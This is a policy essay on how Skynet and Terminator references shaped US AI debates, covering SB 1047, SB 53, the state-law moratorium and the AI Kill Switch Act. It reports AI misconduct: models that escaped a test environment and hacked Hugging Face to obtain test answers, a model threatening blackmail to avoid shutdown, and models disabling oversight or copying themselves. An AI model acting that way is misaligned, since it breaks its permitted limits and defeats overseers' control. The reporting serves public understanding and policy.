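Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a recording of a statement written by ChatGPT and read by a software clone of his voice. He said such advances were "no longer fantasies of science fiction". Nobody used the phrase "science fiction" at any other point in the hearing, and nobody named Skynet, HAL or any film. Dick Durbin of Illinois mentioned *Seinfeld*, the only screen title to come up, because its telephones look so old.

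The senators made many other comparisons. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Cory Booker of New Jersey said there was no putting the genie back in the bottle, and Marcus replied that there were more genies to come. The comparison with social media seems to have mattered most. At least seven senators made it, and most of them regretted that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. This lesson, which Biden also drew, came from their own experience as legislators.

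Human extinction did come up, when Blumenthal read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that Altman had not said what was. Altman then said only that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

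Sam Altman gave the most precise answer on loss of control in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that the AI community had a "berserk wing" that might, deliberately or not, use the technology to kill everyone painfully, and to say what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and tests that a model would have to pass before release. One test he suggested would check whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Kennedy had asked about harm caused by people, which was also the concern of the computer crime laws of the 1980s, while Altman's example was about what the model itself might do.

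Two other questions, both sensible, resembled familiar film plots without mentioning them. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman thought it shouldn't be allowed but agreed it could be done. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked what should happen if the police wanted to search someone because a model had predicted how that person would behave, which is nearly the premise of *Minority Report*.

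Near the end, Hawley listed the dangers he had heard about: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. Marcus remarked that they had hardly talked about long-term risk. Altman thought it right to have spent most of the time on current risks, but asked them to discuss the dangers of more capable systems too. So the distraction that Nature's editors complained of the following month did not happen at this hearing, even though the chairman himself had raised extinction. Later hearings in the series included one on journalism and one on election deepfakes, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*.

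Blumenthal returned to his phrase at a July hearing, saying the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" because it had already arrived. A Fox News opinion piece accused him of equating fiction with fact and said it was unclear which science fiction scenario he had in mind. In May, at least, he had been talking about tools he had just demonstrated, not a fictional scenario.

There appears to be no published count of references to Skynet, *The Terminator* or science fiction in the *Congressional Record* or across hearings. The May hearing, where one might have expected the most such references, had one mention of science fiction and none of a film, but that is a single transcript. A larger count would need careful reading as well as a word search, because Blumenthal used "science fiction" to mean that a danger was real, while others use it to mean that a danger is imaginary. Searching the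 *Record* and hearings would also miss what politicians write on social media.

### SB 1047 and "science-fiction risks"

In 2024 California came close to passing a law to prevent AI catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to turn off models under their direct control. They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

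The shutdown requirement made the bill easy to caricature. In the summer of 2024 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, told the Financial Times that the bill created liabilities for "science-fiction risks" and would frighten anyone who dared to innovate. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar but milder complaint. She repeated the distraction argument in an August letter to Wiener, writing that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs.

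Much of the opposition to California's AI safety bill came from economic concerns rather than doubts about whether the risks were real. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) quotes a letter from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbyists working on the bill. Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it because they feared it would threaten California's lead in the industry.

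Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. He added that leaving California would not help a company, because the bill covered any developer doing business there, and that the large laboratories had already promised to do the testing it required. His case for acting early did not depend on a film either. He told TechCrunch, in a remark quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, that "we have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, supported him, so it was hard to argue that only people influenced by films took the danger seriously.

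Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Twelve days earlier, at a technology conference, he had distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks and said he couldn't solve for everything. This suggests he had picked up the opponents' language or already thought the same way.

Newsom's veto message (2024) is more careful. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost, which he said might make people feel safer than they were. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous, while the bill would have imposed strict standards on a large model doing the most basic tasks. Those standards did not depend on whether anyone was using the system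 in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

The veto message repeatedly contrasts the bill with "real threats", "demonstrable risks", "specific, known risks" and policies "rooted in science and fact", though it never calls a risk fictional. Readers who had followed the debate would easily have inferred a contrast with science fiction. The message also leaves out the shutdown requirement, the part of the bill closest to the films, and begins by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The charge of science fiction probably made the veto easier to defend, but it seems much less likely to have decided the matter, given who was lobbying and what they stood to lose.

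### Loss of control in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 is more explicit about loss of control than the vetoed bill.

| Text | Behaviour it describes | Main duties of developers | Outcome |
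|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | A model that could evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation | Report safety test results to the federal government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | A model that acts with limited human oversight and causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, by conduct that would be a crime if a person did it | Write and follow a safety plan; be able to shut the model down | Newsom vetoed it |
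| SB 53, 2025 | A model that evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents to the state | Newsom signed it |

The test in SB 1047 was whether a model had done something that would be a crime if a person did it, and whether people had been supervising it closely. SB 53 keeps a version of that test but also lists a model's escape from control as a separate danger. Developers must report any loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

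HAL would meet both criteria, but the law mentions no films and makes no assumptions about consciousness or hatred, much like the EU's code of practice, published two months earlier.

A "hypothetical" risk got into a statute within a year partly because SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 did. It has no shutdown requirement, and companies mostly have to publish their own plans and follow them. Newsom had also asked for rules based on evidence, and between the two bills researchers published several experiments in which models deceived their developers or resisted being replaced. These tests were artificial, but they gave legislators something to cite besides films. The idea of a compulsory off switch came back in the AI Kill Switch Act.

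### Greene and the ten-year ban

While SB 53 was going through the California legislature, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from enforcing such laws. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a large tax and spending package. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, had voted for the bill. On 3 June she admitted on X that she had not known about the clause, on pages 278 and 279, and would have voted no if she had, according to NewsNation's *Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene says she’ll oppose Trump’s budget bill over AI*. She threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause still in it.

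Her most quoted words came that week. *The moratorium fight continues*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes her as saying, "I’m not voting for the development of Skynet and the rise of the machines". "Rise of the Machines" is the subtitle of the third *Terminator* film. She also opposed "destroying federalism" in the same sentence, by which she meant taking away the states' right to make their own laws. In another remark she objected to using eminent domain, the compulsory purchase of private land, "to link the future Skynet". This was partly a complaint about property rights, and Skynet stood for the industry and its infrastructure.

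Greene also argued against the ban without citing the film. Becker's Hospital Review's *Greene slams AI regulation ban in ‘spending bill’* reports her argument that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within a decade, and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. This is a strong argument against a ten-year ban, and it does not depend on believing that a computer will start a war. At a House hearing she presided over on 5 June, she called the clause "a pause for 10 years in federalism", according to MeriTalk. She also said that she supported AI in many areas.

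The Skynet remark had a more concrete basis than she may have realised. That same week, the California Senate approved Wiener's new bill, and the ban would probably have made the bill's provisions on loss of control unenforceable. By stopping states from regulating advanced models without setting federal rules instead, the ban would have left companies largely to manage the risk of loss of control themselves. The comparison to Skynet overstates the danger, but it is a reasonable way to point to that gap in regulation.

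### What else moved the Senate

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Greene responded, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now" (The Markup, 2025). There are better explanations for the margin than senators being as alarmed as she was.

As a House member, Greene had no vote in the Senate. Her vote in the House still gave her some leverage, because the House had passed the bill by a single vote and would have to approve the Senate's version. She would have had just as much leverage if she had talked only about federalism.

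Opposition to the ban also began before Greene's campaign and extended beyond it. In May, before the House voted, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing it. In the week of Greene's remarks, 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, did the same. Hawley said the clause "better be out", and Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey condemned it.

Their reasons varied:

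- Republican dissenters in Congress argued that the ban would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe the rights of the states, according to The Markup.
- Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University who studies technology and privacy, told PolitiFact that ten years was "a whole generation" for children, and that nobody could undo the experiment afterwards.
- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the New York Times that ten years was too long for a technology changing so fast. He began with a test in which one of his company's models threatened to reveal a user's affair in order to avoid being shut down, and told readers that this was not fiction.

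Amodei's argument was closest to Greene's in substance, since a machine that resists being switched off is the core of the *Terminator* story. But he argued from an experiment, and felt he had to separate it from fiction before readers would take it seriously.

*Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, supported the ban because he considered it vital for national security. Greene's remark did not persuade him to drop it. The ban also survived the Senate's procedural review, in which an official removes clauses that have too little to do with the budget. It survived because Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, had made it a condition of federal money for broadband. Greene responded by calling it a "POISON PILL" in a post quoted in The Daily Signal's *'Big,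 Beautiful Bill' Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement*.

In the last days before the vote, the outcome depended on Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had been working with Cruz on a compromise. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) describes a five-year ban under which states could still have enforced general laws that affected AI, provided those laws did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on it. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives.

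None of these concerns was new to her. At the Altman hearing two years earlier, she had complained that OpenAI's music software could imitate the country singer Garth Brooks, asked how artists would be paid, and called for a national privacy law. Blumenthal mentioned at the hearing that she was working with him on a bill to protect children online. Her objections in 2025 follow directly from these interests, which did not include Skynet.

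After the deal collapsed, Blackburn, Markey, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins proposed removing the clause. Inside Privacy reports that only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against their amendment. Even Cruz voted for it. Some of the 99 senators in favor were abandoning a clause that had already lost, not opposing the ban on principle. The contest had been over a handful of Republican votes, and the arguments made to those senators were mostly about children, artists, deepfakes and states' rights.

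Greene's remark probably helped in a smaller way. It was short and funny, so journalists repeated it, and it made opposition to the ban visible among Trump's supporters, many of whom would not have read a letter from attorneys general. This gives the legibility claim some support, but it is hard to find a senator whose vote the remark would explain.

The victory was also incomplete. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that again tied broadband money to state AI laws. It directed officials to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding, as far as federal law allowed.

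### A warning and an insult

Greene's use of Skynet as a warning was unusual among the politicians in these episodes. Most of those who wanted rules for powerful models, including Biden's officials, Wiener and Blumenthal, kept film characters out of their formal arguments, as the campaigners against killer robots had done in their papers for governments. Opponents of such rules were more willing to mention fiction, because it helped their case. Ng did not have to show that a model could never escape control if his listeners already thought the idea came from a film.

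The Fox News piece gives the fullest case for keeping fiction out of AI policy. It argues that policymakers do not consult stories when they write tax law, and that a fictional AI resembles a real one about as closely as a teddy bear resembles a grizzly. Rules written against imaginary machines, it warns, could deprive the country of benefits in medicine and economic growth. It treats Biden's viewing of *Mission: Impossible* as a prominent example of the mistake, although there is little evidence that the film shaped his executive order. The piece itself opens with the last scene of *Terminator 2*, and concedes that such references appeal because most people have thought about AI only through science fiction.

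A milder form of the complaint is easier to accept. The *Springfield News-Sun* reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, said lawmakers needed a clear-eyed understanding of the technology. The article contrasted this with ideas people have taken from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Obernolte's advice leaves open whether loss of control is a real risk, whereas the phrase "science-fiction risks" implies that it is not.

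People can also dismiss AI risks without mentioning fiction. Calling them "hypothetical" does this more politely, and calling other risks "demonstrable" does it by implication. In June 2025, while Greene was talking about Skynet, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, the administration said the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The journalist Garrison Lovely, cited in Transformer, observed that the announcement did not mention loss of control.

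## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed that during a test in July 2026, its models got out of a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident came close to demonstrating loss of control, which the Trump administration had left off its list of "demonstrable risks" thirteen months before the disclosure. Within five days of the announcement, the Associated Press was calling the event "Skynet Day".

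### Two disclosures, five days apart

Hugging Face announced the intrusion first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an "autonomous AI agent system" carried out from start to finish. The company had detected the attack earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

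On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the intruder as a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment with no direct internet access. To find the upper limit of their abilities, it had made them less likely to refuse and run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting such attacks. The models worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to get them.

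OpenAI's security team noticed the activity. Hugging Face's team had already stopped the intrusion on its own systems by the time the two companies spoke. In later updates, OpenAI said the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to sell. It had since deactivated the model and restricted access to it. The models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident, and into a few more during other tests. METR and Redwood Research, which study the safety of AI models, agreed to assess the models' behaviour.

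On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

### How it became "Skynet Day"

Journalists were using the vocabulary of the films within a day. On 22 July the German broadcaster DW ran *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). But OpenAI's statement does not contain the word "rogue", and Sam Altman had called the event "a significant security incident". The word came from journalists, and by 23 July the sponsors of a bill in Congress were using it.

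"Skynet Day" appeared on 26 July in an Associated Press article by Kellman and Bahr (2026), *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*. They introduced it as "the new shorthand for July 22, 2026", the day after OpenAI's announcement and at least six days after the intrusion. They named no one who had coined or used the phrase. Fortune ran the article under the headline *James Cameron tried to warn us* and also presented the phrase as established shorthand, and the Associated Press used it as the title of a captioned photograph. The phrase seems to have had little circulation beyond these and other reprints, and it looks more like a news agency's label than a nickname the public had adopted. The one member of the public whom Kellman and Bahr quote on Skynet was a Reddit user joking about Lavender, a system the Israeli military uses to help identify targets.

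Their comparison was more careful than the label. In their view, the incident matched the films because an AI had learned and acted in ways its creators did not anticipate. They compared this to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* working out how to open a door, and to HAL reading the astronauts' lips. But they wrote that the Skynet of the films, with its self-awareness and nuclear war, "is not at hand". They also doubted that Cameron had meant *The Terminator* as a warning, since legend has it that the idea came to him in a fever dream. Cameron himself had said in 2024 that "the Skynet problem" was "an actual thing".

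The headline and opening are more alarming than the paragraphs that follow, as in the coverage discussed earlier. The photograph's caption, in the Associated Press' *Skynet Day* (2026), adds that "popular culture influences how people think".

Other reactions did not refer to Cameron's films. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told his colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident". A reporter for Fortune (2026), reading Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack while on the underground, wondered whether the next passenger was peering at her "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, made the opposite complaint, that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied.

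### How closely the event fits the story

Set against the five features that recur in the films, the event matches poorly.

| Feature of the archetype | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| A single machine | Several agents, running on at least two models, that exchanged messages |
| An awakening | Nobody reported one |
| Hostility | None towards people; the models were after test answers |
| Body or weapons | No body, though the test was of their ability to attack computers |
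| Shutdown | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion; OpenAI later deactivated the prototype |

The models' escape from the enclosure OpenAI had built does match the fiction. OpenAI said they were "hyperfocused" on the test and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". This fits the researchers' argument about agents that pursue a goal too persistently. Unlike the agent in the coin experiment, the models had roughly the goal OpenAI gave them, a good score, but they pursued it by means that OpenAI had tried to rule out.

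The nearest film is probably *WarGames*, which Kellman and Bahr don't mention. The models took a test too far, as WOPR does with its game, and they also got into a stranger's computer to look for something, as Lightman does. American law still has trouble with that combination, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intend to get into a computer without permission, and there is no sign that any person intended this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability.

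The intrusion counts as loss of control under the EU's code of practice, since OpenAI for a time could not reliably direct its models, but it does not meet the stricter definition in the international review led by Bengio, because the two companies regained control within days.

The missing safeguards make the event less frightening in one respect, because ordinary customers use models with the filters on. But OpenAI had also meant the closed environment to provide containment, and it failed to do so.

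Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, wrote in the opinion piece *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that the model was not malicious and "was just trying to finish its homework", and that this "should scare you more, not less". He reasoned that an agent without malice had still broken out of an enclosure designed to hold it, so one that somebody had given bad intentions could do worse. His argument keeps the alarm of the films but drops the evil machine, which Javorsky and Eden objected to.

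### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would legally require that systems can be shut down, whereas the European Parliament's 2017 resolution had only recommended that designers include kill switches.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Act would exempt systems that a company provides only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

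Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the work to an earlier version.

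The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve its records and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the department would check that it had done so. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review, and a request left unanswered after five days would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

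### Where the triggers come from

The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out. That was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI took responsibility, so the incident can't have shaped the text, though it could have helped win support for the bill. The comparisons below set each trigger beside the incident, earlier research and law, and the films.

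| Behaviour that would allow an order | July incident | Research and earlier law | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down | Not reported | Tests in which models resisted being replaced | Skynet, HAL |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million | No | Similar thresholds, set higher, in California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | Usual, on a far larger scale |
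| Hiding an ability, intention or action from monitoring | Not reported | Tests of deception; SB 53's duty to report it | HAL, Ava |
| Pursuing a goal that nobody intended, for example by altering safety restrictions | Partly | Experiments such as the one with the coin | HAL, Colossus |
| Getting hold of its own weights without permission | No | Tests of whether models can copy themselves | Hardly at all |

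Research and earlier laws account for all five triggers. The films also account for most of them, so the text alone can't show which mattered more, but the last trigger, access to weights, suggests that the laboratories did. A model that had its own weights could run somewhere its developer couldn't shut it down, a risk that screenwriters in the 1980s had no reason to think of.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also cites controlled tests, quoting Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute on models that tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. Neither the release nor Lieu's article mentions a film. Lieu compared the kill switch to those in factories, subways and jet skis, and the shutdown power to government recalls of food and cars.

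The other motive was a Commerce Department order of 12 June, which used export rules to require Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Lieu complained that officials had improvised with a trade measure that let them choose only between doing nothing and forcing a worldwide shutdown.

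The bill probably does not address the intrusion, although the press release claims that it "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". An event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to find a system's flaws), and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test. Fox News (2026) concluded that the incident would "probably not" have triggered the bill. The bill also does not cover the prototype, because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone.

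The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a lawyer might argue that the test ended when the models left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a penalty would dispute that the test had ended. The sponsors could close this gap by adding that a test stops counting as a test once a model reaches outside systems.

The same gap affects the cases Rep. Ted Lieu cited later. On 6 August, according to his office, he told CNBC that the unauthorised hacks by advanced models made it urgent to pass the bill that year. Anthropic's three cases had also happened during tests. An order to shut down would have added little in July, since OpenAI had itself deactivated the prototype. The enclosure failed, and the bill sets no standard for it.

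### "Skynet panic" and the month's other bills

In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), Jeff Charles, a writer for the conservative site Townhall, wrote that the bill would require a switch in case AI "turns into Skynet", then conceded that this was "a bit of an exaggeration—but not by much". He joked that the government could also act if an AI began building robots to travel through time and assassinate John Connor, the hero of the *Terminator* films. His summary of the bill lists the triggers accurately, but the joke makes the bill sound sillier than the summary does.

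A supporter of the bill also used the film. Yona (2026), explaining the bill for the legal site FindLaw, opened with *The Terminator* and wrote that the sponsors wanted to make sure advanced models did not take it as a future to work towards. Both writers presumably chose the film because readers would know it.

Charles's other charge, that the bill is a power grab, deserves more attention. His headline claim that the government could shut AI down "on a whim" is wrong, because an order would require a covered incident, consultation and a report to Congress. But the government would have wide discretion. The trigger for an unintended goal sets no minimum level of harm and mentions critical infrastructure only as an example. Models often pursue unintended goals in small ways, and the bill does not specify how much evidence the department would need. However, the Commerce Department took two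 models offline in June without such a law, so the bill might give companies clearer rights than they have now.

Most of that month's other bills on advanced AI concerned testing and information:

- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, would set up tests for advanced models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan promoted again after Coxon's warning in September, was also Jay Obernolte's bill. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.
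- A bill from Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs would have the agency responsible for nuclear weapons evaluate advanced AI for nuclear risks.
- A bill from Donald Beyer and others would require human command responsibility over the armed forces' autonomous weapons.

Lau and colleagues list these among dozens of technology bills. Work on at least two of the bills seems to have begun before the intrusion, although together they look like a response to it. Warner can't have drafted his in an afternoon, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors had published in June. Similarly, bills on computer crime were already pending when *WarGames* opened in 1983. On 31 July, a group of watchdog organisations and experts responded directly to the intrusion by asking Congress to investigate it.

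In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed in the "lame duck" session, the last weeks before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post there.

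### Whether opinion moved

Americans were uneasy about AI before July. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, and a growing number of people who thought it did more harm than good in their daily lives. In early June, Weimer's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) reported that three-quarters of Americans thought AI could not make ethical decisions.

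YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 adults from 25 to 27 July, as "Skynet Day" was appearing in the press. It found that 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, about the same share as Weimer had reported, and that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described an October poll in which 64% thought so. The polls differ in wording and method, but they show no sign of a jump in either share.

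The best comparison comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked the same question before and after the incident. In September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which Quinnipiac called little changed from March. The question may be a poor test of the incident's effect, since someone alarmed by a break-in at a company they had never heard of might still find AI useful at work.

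Other polls suggest that views of AI worsened over the year, but they don't show that the July intrusion contributed. Semafor reported that nearly four in ten adults in a Gallup and Bentley University survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The increase could have many causes, including worry about jobs, and Quinnipiac had already found attitudes worsening by March.

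Fear of catastrophe was widespread by the autumn. Quinnipiac found 73% of adults at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity, and attributed this to warnings from AI companies' own leaders. Both polls came out after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction in the headlines, so even a measured rise in fear would be hard to attribute to the intrusion. Ortutay and Sanders described an escape from human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. About eight in ten respondents to their poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

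Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, autonomous agents harming humanity or people using AI to do it. Two months after an AI had broken out of a test and hacked a company by itself, 33% chose the agents and 52% chose people using AI.

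## The dispute over comparing AI risk to The Terminator

Journalists were comparing the July intrusion to Skynet within five days, but many of the people who worry most about losing control of AI wish reporters would pick another example. They have argued among themselves since at least 2007 about whether the comparison is useful. Some critics say it is inaccurate, for instance because the film shows a malicious machine when the real danger involves no malice, and anyone can check such objections against the films and the research. Others worry that it is unpersuasive, for instance because listeners will laugh, which only evidence about audiences can settle. Writers on all sides tend to move from one kind of objection to the other.

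### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of highly intelligent machines for more than two decades, complained in 2007 that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. He argued that people who make it treat the film as a historical precedent, even though they don't believe it predicts the future. When told that someone may build a very smart AI, they respond that this led to nuclear war, as though the war had happened in another country.

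Yudkowsky argued that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a screenwriter has to choose one, fill in the details and make it entertaining. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out with no enemy to fight, although that may be much more likely than heroes beating off an army of robots. Someone who asks whether machines will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has therefore picked one very specific future out of an enormous number, with no evidence that singles it out. Films like this lead people to ask who would win a war between humans and machines instead of the questions Yudkowsky thought mattered more, such as how many kinds of mind an AI could have and how much depends on the way it starts out.

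This objection would hold even if the film proved accurate, because the script would still have been a guess. But it works better against using a film as evidence than against using one as an illustration. Someone who has independent reasons to expect trouble and mentions Skynet to save time isn't generalising from the film. Yudkowsky's answer was that listeners can't treat the film as only an illustration, because two hours of it affect their judgement in ways that deliberate effort hardly undoes. The experiment with *Robot and Frank* supports him only in part, since the film had a lasting effect on what students could picture but not on whether they wanted a robot.

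### Malice, robots and consciousness

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives a fuller list of what the films get wrong. It identifies three misconceptions that newspaper stories about a robot uprising combine. People worry that machines will become conscious, but someone hit by a driverless car is harmed whether or not the car feels anything. They worry that machines will become evil, when the danger is a very competent machine whose goals differ from ours. Engineers building a dam will flood an anthill even if they don't hate ants. And they worry about robots, although a superintelligent system with an internet connection could manipulate markets and political leaders, or pay people to do its work.

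Those are all claims about accuracy. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, also made a claim about persuasion on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021. The host, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was real. Piper answered that she didn't think AI risk looked much like *Terminator*, and that films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject, because people who think of them conclude that the idea is ridiculous. She offered Philip Morris, the cigarette company, as a better comparison.

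Her worry about ridicule was reasonable, since disarmament organisations had refused to take up killer robots for the same reason. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collects the insults that sceptics have used about people who worry about AI, and "Terminator-like fantasies" is one of the milder ones. He also complains that anyone who has seen the film feels qualified to join either side of the debate.

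### The case for saying yes

A year later, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) replied in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. skluug would have told Yglesias that, time travel aside, the danger was completely real. The essay reduces the case to two claims, that people may build an AI more powerful than they are and that it may not share their goals. Both are plausible, which is why screenwriters keep using them and why some researchers are worried.

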